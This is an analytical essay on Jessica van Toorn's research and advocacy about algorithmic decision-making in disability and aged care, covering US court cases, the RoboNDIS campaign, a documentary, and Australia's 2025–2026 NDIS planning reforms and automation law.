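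Van Toorn calls this a relational ethics because whether a technology is just depends on which relationships people value in a given setting and what they stand to lose. On this view, the same device can be just in one home and unjust in another, whether or not its source code is public. Monitoring that lets a woman with dementia stay in her own house supports her self-determination, but if her family or a care company uses it to replace visits, it damages a relationship she may value more than safety.

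People who think an agency is automating to save money also have a reason to distrust the system, even when its first results look fair, because the agency can tighten the formula later.

This account of how people reason is believable but difficult to turn into rules. A regulator can check whether an agency gave reasons for a decision far more easily than whether a system respects a caring relationship. The interests can also conflict, as when monitoring reassures a daughter but humiliates her mother. Many participants were early adopters of smart home devices and found them useful, but van Toorn said on the podcast that not everyone could afford them. For people who can't, cost may matter more than the ethical distinctions.

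### Tactics against government algorithms

A 2023 fellowship at Cardiff's Data Justice Lab shifted van Toorn's focus from disabled people's views of these systems to how they respond to them. Dela Cruz described plans for an online workshop and two reports, one for advocates and one to guide policymakers on involving disabled people in decisions about automation. The workshop, held that June with five speakers and twenty participants, informed van Toorn's *United Against Algorithms* (2024), a primer written mainly for scholars and activists.

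The primer has seven case studies, four of them from the United States. American lawyers won the clearest victories in court, mostly on procedural grounds. In Idaho, a computer calculated yearly support budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and the state sent out notices of reductions without explaining them. A court held that this denied people due process, because they could not challenge a cut they did not understand. It ordered the state to restore budgets to their level before July 2011 and not to cut them again until it had supplied notices that the court approved. The order let the state keep using the budget tool, but in 2016 the court held that the tool also violated due process, because it was unreliable and produced arbitrary results.

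In West Virginia, a contractor used a proprietary algorithm to set budgets. A judge restored the plaintiffs' benefits while the case continued, then dismissed most of it in 2018 because the state had substantially changed its system.

In 2016, Arkansas introduced a 286-question assessment that cut the care of some people with cerebral palsy from eight hours a day to four or five. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas told the workshop about clients with bedsores and clients lying in their own waste. Many individual appeals failed. A federal suit over inadequate notices then stopped the cuts for several thousand people, but the state rewrote the notices and resumed the cuts some months later. De Liban's team next sued in state court, arguing that officials had adopted the algorithm without the required public notice, and the suit invalidated the whole system. Meanwhile, the people affected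 spoke at public and legislative hearings until legislators told the agency to find another system. De Liban thought this pressure kept the state from undoing the court victories. Some people were worse off under the replacement system, and Legal Aid represented them too.

The rulings on notices and rule-making were narrower than the Idaho finding about the tool itself. They required officials to explain their decisions or to follow the law on adopting new rules, and an agency that does both can keep making cuts. Still, delaying cuts by even a few months matters a great deal to someone who gets four hours of care back.

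When people cannot see how a system works, they have to find out before they can respond to it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families from 1 to 20 to help child welfare staff decide which reports to investigate. The American Civil Liberties Union, working with outside data analysts, compared cases that were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a history of behavioural health treatment. That history raised the score by up to three points. After press coverage, the US Justice Department opened an investigation, and the county has reportedly removed some disability data from the tool.

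The Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People had less evidence to work from. Its members noticed that the Department for Work and Pensions kept investigating them for fraud and finding nothing. With the legal organisation Foxglove, the coalition sought a judicial review to make the department disclose whether its software targeted disabled people. The case was still under way when the primer was published. Members had also occupied the foyer of a departmental office, where police heard that they wanted to ask some questions and considered this reasonable.

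Van Toorn mainly advises combining lawsuits with law reform, public awareness campaigns and community organising, because courts usually act only after people have been harmed. The Arkansas case supports this advice well. But van Toorn chose several of the cases to demonstrate the power of legal action, so they are not evidence of how often it works. Legal action in these cases also depended heavily on outside lawyers. Rick Burgess of the Manchester coalition said that after 15 years of austerity, disabled people's organisations were running "on fumes".

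At the workshop, the journalist and activist Asher Wolf described how a state families department, a health department and the national welfare agency might each flag a disabled parent's file, perhaps meaning to help, until the flags made child protection staff suspicious. Van Toorn calls this "compounding harm". A lawsuit against one agency would not solve the problem. Marie Johnson, who had led the Nadia chatbot project, said that nobody yet knew how large the combined effect was.

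### RoboNDIS

Johnson also co-founded RoboNDIS, the main Australian campaign in the primer. Mark Toomey, an IT governance specialist whose son has a severe brain injury and receives NDIS support, started it as a Facebook group in August 2022. *Save Our NDIS*, a page on Johnson's website, dates the formal launch to 14 April 2023. The campaigners want a royal commission into the NDIA's use of automation and a class action for people it has harmed.

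The order comes from legal advice. Toomey writes on his fundraising page, *#RoboNDIS Royal Commission Campaign*, that a senior barrister told the group to identify a cause of action and assemble clear evidence. A royal commission could obtain that evidence. Johnson made the same case to Mason in *Push for a Royal Commission into ‘robo-NDIS’*, pointing out that the independent NDIS review then under way could not compel witnesses or protect staff who spoke out.

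Toomey took robodebt as the model, but there the government agreed to redress before the inquiry. According to Mason, by the time the robodebt commission held its hearings in 2023, the government had already agreed to refund $720 million, cancel $400 million in debts and pay $112 million in compensation. However, an error in a support budget is harder to prove than a false debt, so Toomey's order, with the inquiry first, may suit his case better than the precedent suggests.

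Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, had attacked the Coalition's plan as "RoboPlanning" while in opposition. How (2023) reported in *Shorten backs ethical automation for NDIS assessments* that in April 2023 he called for more automation in NDIS assessments within an "ethical framework" and criticised the previous government for removing the human element. How reported in *No 'massive algorithm program' in the NDIS* that two months later Shorten denied there was any "massive algorithm program" to fit people into a narrow band of packages.

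His denial is consistent with van Toorn's description of the typical support package, which planners are free to change. The disagreement is over how often planners change it, and the NDIA could settle this by publishing the figures.

Johnson goes further, saying that the same people created robodebt and RoboNDIS using the same systems. She was well placed to know because she ran the NDIA's technology authority when automation came into planning. That role also gives her a stake in how people remember the period, so her claim needs documents to support it.

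Toomey's fundraising page for the campaign showed $1,855 raised towards a goal of $20,000. By the time of UNSW's article on the documentary about the campaign, the Facebook group had more than 700 members and was still seeking a class action. Toomey also stood as an independent candidate, according to Navigating Disability's podcast episode *Mark Toomey*.

### *I Am Not a Number*

Jeni Lee, ADM+S's documentary filmmaker, directed *I Am Not a Number*, and van Toorn co-produced it. They made it in consultation with RoboNDIS activists. On the podcast, van Toorn said the aim was to turn a dry, abstract problem into human stories told in people's own words.

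The seven people in the film are Mark Toomey, Marie Johnson, Erin McGrath, Kaili Metani, Paris Zarmairian, Olisama and Paul. McGrath, who is autistic, joined the NDIS after a severe attack of multiple sclerosis. She says that the NDIA sees only a diagnosis. Metani has two daughters with rare neurological disorders and describes a "constant battle" with the agency. Zarmairian, who is both an NDIS participant and a support coordinator, has seen many autistic people receive almost identical plans.

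Zarmairian blames an algorithm for this, but planners may have copied old plans, as they may also have done with the plans that had the wrong name on them. The film is good evidence of what dealing with the NDIA is like for these people, but much weaker evidence of what the software did. Van Toorn told UNSW that people can ask for a review of their plan but cannot challenge how the agency turned their needs into data. The Idaho court objected to something similar, a budget cut that people had no way to understand.

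The people in the film see some use for technology. Zarmairian would like automation to collect data on which supports work. Johnson calls technology a "liberator" for some people but says ethics and co-design are missing from the NDIS. McGrath sees a future mainly for assistive devices.

ADM+S's *I am not a number* (2024) announced the film's launch in Melbourne on 29 August 2024, with a panel of participants and filmmakers. The public broadcaster SBS made the film available nationally on its streaming service on 20 May 2025, according to ADM+S's *I Am Not a Number* (2025). Freeview's *I Am Not A Number*, a television listing, also shows a 20-minute SBS broadcast at 2:50 pm on 3 December, the International Day of People with Disability. The film's critical reception is hard to judge because most of what has been published about it comes from UNSW and ADM+S, which helped make it.

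## Public argument over NDIS and aged care algorithms, 2022–2026

When Bill Shorten announced a review of the NDIS in October 2022, the plan for independent assessments had been abandoned for over a year, but the NDIA was still using algorithms to draft people's budgets. Van Toorn, Scully and Soldatic (2022) raised two objections in *NDIS plans rely on algorithms to judge need*. First, the typical support package assumes that people of similar age, disability and level of function all need and want similar things. Second, it hides a political choice. The NDIA had described the generated plans as the link between the scheme's total funding and each person's share, so it could lower the benchmark when money was tight, and participants would see only that their plan had shrunk.

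The second objection is stronger because it holds even if the average is accurate. But the article's figures do not show that the NDIA did this. In the second half of 2021, 34 per cent of participants had their funding cut by more than 5 per cent, ten percentage points more than in 2019–20. Managers could have produced the same result by telling planners to be stricter. Appeals had risen by more than 700 per cent since 2016, but the scheme was also growing very fast in those years.

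Van Toorn and colleagues wanted the review to consider whether these tools suited a scheme meant to give disabled people control of their support, but they did not ask for a ban. ADM+S also made a submission to the review.

### A new way to assess need

The review reported in December 2023 and recommended a more standard assessment. It found that the existing process favoured people who could afford to get reports from doctors and therapists. Bruce Bonyhady, who had coined "roboplanning", co-chaired the review, so support for standard assessment extended beyond people who had liked the 2021 plan.

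In September 2025 the NDIA announced that it had licensed a questionnaire called the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, or I-CAN (NDIA, 2025). *How people are assessed for the NDIS is changing* (Van Toorn and Dickinson, 2025) explains that an assessor interviews the person for about three hours on 12 areas of life, such as mobility, communication and relationships. Each area gets one score for how often the person needs support and another for how intense that support must be. The answers come mainly from the person being assessed.

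Van Toorn and Helen Dickinson, a professor of public service research at UNSW, thought the announcement left out the most important part, how the scores would determine funding. They saw a conflict of interest in having the NDIA both judge need and pay for support. A points formula is easy to tighten later, and they cited Britain, where this had happened to individual budgets. They also worried that the interview would miss the needs of some autistic people, who may habitually hide their difficulties in social situations.

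Other critics objected to self-reporting itself. Stevie Lang Howson, a disability advocate and NDIS participant, told SBS that the NDIA had never trusted disabled people to state their needs without evidence, so it was hard to believe that it suddenly would. This complicates van Toorn and Scully's earlier argument about epistemic injustice, which should support assessments based on people's own accounts, because some disabled people want a professional's report as protection. The two positions are compatible if people can choose to add outside evidence, as some in the disability community had requested.

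That November, the Guardian's *Government Using Machine Learning to Aid in NDIS Planning, Documents Reveal* (2025) reported that documents released under freedom of information laws showed the NDIA was using machine learning to draft budgets for first plans. The NDIA replied that it did not use AI for any decision on funding or eligibility. Both statements can be true, since the software recommends a budget and an official decides. Van Toorn told the newspaper that the official's role was important, but that a planner with targets to meet might go along with the recommendation. She did not think machine learning was necessarily bad for straightforward cases, but said it would struggle with anyone who did not fit neatly into a box, which she suggested was most people.

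### The December 2025 article

On 3 December 2025 the Guardian published *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), an account of an internal NDIA briefing. It reported that, under the plan put to staff, a computer program would generate funding and support plans that staff could not change. The next day the Guardian published van Toorn's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* (2025), the clearest public statement of her position.

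Software would calculate each budget from assessment data, so a wrong assessment would produce a wrong budget. Van Toorn argues that the data will be least accurate for people whose disabilities are complex or fluctuating, or whose lives are made harder by poverty, discrimination or contact with the prison system. A planner could correct the budget under the existing process, but under the new one the official could only accept or reject it, and the appeals tribunal could not amend it either. On this argument, the errors would go uncorrected and would most harm the people least able to bear them. For some, a smaller budget would mean fewer showers or a move into an institution.

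Van Toorn concedes that disabled people know the biases of human decision-makers all too well, and that a more automated process may be good enough in clear-cut cases, where it could also reduce delays. But those cases would be a minority if, as van Toorn had said a month earlier, most people do not fit neatly into a box.

The article doesn't adequately support its claim about who bears the errors. A questionnaire can overestimate need as well as underestimate it, and a rule against changing the result leaves both kinds of error uncorrected. But people who get too much have no reason to complain, while those who get too little have to notice the mistake and pursue it, which takes time, energy and often a lawyer. The conclusion is therefore probably right even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

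Most of the argument depends on the claim that nobody can amend the budget. In *a new way of planning*, the NDIA promises that trained staff will always approve plans and that participants can still go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Neither promise resolves van Toorn's objection, because approving a budget is different from being able to change it. DARU's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* makes the same complaint about the tribunal, which it says could hear a case but could not vary the plan.

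### The process as it stood in late 2026

The government delayed the new process from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027 to allow more consultation and testing. *New Framework Planning Rules*, a consultation paper published by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing in August 2026, sets out the details. Adults will move to the new process gradually, and the department expects to have moved all participants by December 2030.

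An NDIA assessor will interview the participant using a modified version of I-CAN. A second questionnaire will cover living arrangements, education, work, equipment and help from family and friends. Participants who need, for example, a wheelchair or support with epilepsy may also need one or more of 23 targeted assessments. For most of these, the assessor will look for reports from health professionals. The assessor will then write a report, and a second official, the delegate, will check that it is complete.

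The NDIA will next calculate funding in 18 categories, using methods that vary by type of support. Complex home modifications will need quotes, while behaviour support will have set funding levels. For help at home, the NDIA will estimate the hours of support a person needs and multiply them by the hourly cost. It will adjust funding for people in remote areas. Participants can spend most of the total as they like on approved supports, and a plan can last up to five years.

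This improves on the 2021 plan, with its 400 profiles, in one important way, because a budget based on hours and prices is easier to check. For example, a woman who needs 20 hours of help a week can see if the NDIA has paid for only 12. The second questionnaire also answers part of van Toorn's objection about social circumstances, because it records whether a person has family to help. The department's examples of these circumstances do not include poverty or discrimination.

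Converting I-CAN scores into hours of support is still the hard part. The department promised to publish details of the calculation later in 2026, after more testing. In September, Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, objected that nobody had validated the budget algorithm and that Australia's medical device regulator had not approved it. The department describes the assessment method as independently validated. But that does not validate the budget formula, which could fund too few hours even if the questionnaire measures need reliably. The NDIA is running mock assessments with participants partly to find out whether the budgets are appropriate, which suggests it does not yet know.

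The August paper moves a little towards van Toorn's position on amending budgets. A participant who disputes the assessment report can ask for a replacement assessment, and the delegate will help decide whether one is needed. That would fix a wrong answer about how often someone needs help in the shower, but the new answers would go through the same formula. The delegate will also "review" the budget, but the paper does not describe a power to set a different amount. Staff will be able to vary a plan in a crisis or for small changes, again using the budget method.

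### The 2026 law

Meanwhile, on 14 May 2026, the government introduced a bill to Parliament containing a much larger set of changes. In *The government plans to tighten NDIS eligibility. Here’s what’s likely to change*, van Toorn and Dickinson (2026) drew attention to provisions that had received little notice in budget week, including wider use of automated decisions.

Under the bill as introduced, the head of the NDIA could use a computer program to pay or reject claims and to approve plans of the existing kind. The minister could later add other decisions by legislative instrument, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government's explanatory memorandum listed new framework planning and checks on an applicant's age and residency as possible additions.

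The changes passed the Senate on 18 August by 28 votes to 12 after a deal between the major parties, as InDaily Qld's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) reported. Royal assent followed on 20 August. The power to automate administrative actions took effect a week later, according to People with Disability Australia's guide *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026).

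Amendments made in the House in July require the NDIA to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) presents the notice period as time for people to understand a process before it begins, but a week is hardly enough time to object. An independent reviewer must also examine the whole law in 2029.

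According to PWDA, the government has also said that it will automate only decisions with clear and objective rules, that a person will make any decision that requires judgement, and that participants will keep their review rights. The first commitment would still allow budgets to be automated, because once the budget method is a set of fixed steps, calculating a budget is itself a decision with clear and objective rules. The officials who designed the scoring and the formula have already made the judgements for all participants. Because the formula will be part of the law, a court may find it harder to strike down than robodebt, which had no legal basis.

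Descriptions of the law differ depending on whether they cover what it does now or what it permits. The department's fact sheet gives processing claims and payments as examples of what computers will do. After the law passed, van Toorn, in *NDIS changes*, described it as allowing automated tools to assess eligibility and plan supports, and said much of the detail was still undecided. The explanatory memorandum supports van Toorn's description of planning, but its only examples for eligibility were age and residency, which are simple facts. Whether a computer will decide if someone is disabled enough to qualify depends on rules that the government has not yet made.

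That question becomes pressing on 1 January 2028, when a standard assessment of functional capacity will replace lists of diagnoses in deciding who can enter the scheme. The NDIA will also reassess existing participants over three years. An error in eligibility matters more than one in a budget, because an applicant who falls just below the threshold gets nothing. In April 2026, in *NDIS eligibility will be based on ‘functional capacity’, not diagnostic labels*, van Toorn welcomed the move towards need but warned that it would depend on the tools and the professionals using them. Van Toorn also wrote that if algorithms decide who gets support, the public must be able to examine the algorithm, the model, its classification rules and its training data. Seven days' notice of "certain" arrangements falls well short of that. The Parliamentary Library quoted van Toorn on both points in its briefing.

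### The government's case

The NDIA argues that the new planning process will treat people with similar needs more consistently, spare them from paying for some expensive reports and give them more freedom over how they spend their money. It also says that staff will spend more time with each participant. These are real benefits, and the first two address problems that the independent review found. Van Toorn does not dispute that the old process was unfair.

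Cost is the other reason. NDIS spending grew by 22 per cent in 2022–23 and by 11.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, still above the government's target of 8 per cent. The 2026 budget projected savings of $37.8 billion over four years from the reforms as a whole. Mark Butler, the minister, argued in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* that the law would make the scheme safer, clearer and more sustainable.

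The savings affect how much people should trust the new tools, even though few think the NDIS could keep growing at 22 per cent a year. Butler said that initial modelling put the number of participants at about 600,000 by the end of the decade, down from 774,456 in March 2026, but admitted that the eligibility rules had not been worked out. Because the budget already includes a forecast, whoever sets the threshold will be under pressure to choose one that produces roughly that number. This is a better example of the political choice van Toorn, Scully and Soldatic described in 2022 than any they had at the time.

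From 1 October 2026, as people's plans come up for renewal or reassessment, the NDIA is halving the affected budgets for social and community participation and cutting those for building daily living skills by 10 per cent. These first large cuts did not need an algorithm to judge anyone's needs, and Parliament could see and debate the percentages. It will be much harder to debate a change in how many hours of support a particular I-CAN score is worth, unless the government publishes the calculation.

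### The aged care algorithm

Australia already had a system that staff could not overrule. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has sorted older people who apply for help at home into eight funding levels. In the Guardian's *Algorithm-based tool for home support funding is cruel and inhumane* (2026), clinicians and carers called it "cruel" and "inhumane" and said it stripped away clinical expertise and left people with too little support. Van Toorn wrote about the tool a month later, in March 2026.

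According to *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, a Pearls and Irritations article opposing the tool, the government barred assessors from changing the result because officials believed they had been approving more care than people needed. Officials pointed to $4.2 billion in unspent funds under the previous program. According to the article, older people had good reasons for not spending everything. A shortage of care workers would also leave money unspent, so the unspent funds are weak evidence that assessors were too generous. Even if some were, the government could have required written reasons for each override and audited the assessors who made the most overrides.

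According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation and complaints were rising significantly. An expert who had helped design the system was also unhappy with it. Davy, a senior lecturer in public policy at the Australian National University, called on the government to stop using the algorithm until the Ombudsman had finished investigating, or at least to publish the algorithm. The government announced a review in June.

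Complaints alone cannot show how often the tool is wrong, but the case is relevant to van Toorn's argument about the NDIS. The program was already in operation when Kate Chaney, an independent MP, told Parliament that its human decision-makers could not override results they believed were incorrect.

Chaney's bill would require transparency, human oversight and review rights wherever federal agencies automate decisions. Wright (2026) reported in September, in *No more Robodebt*, that it would carry out two recommendations of the robodebt royal commission that the government had accepted but not implemented. Chaney accepted that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people. Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's organisation COTA Australia, wanted anyone affected by an automated decision to have access to a person with authority to change it. Labor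 has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass without the government's support.

### Writing on AI in other institutions

Van Toorn has also written about AI outside disability and aged care, including a 2024 submission with the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall on AI in the public sector, *Key questions for AI in public institutions* with Tanja Dreher in 2025, and *AI and the Corporate University* with Aris in 2026. She does not appear to have commented publicly on advanced AI or catastrophic risk.
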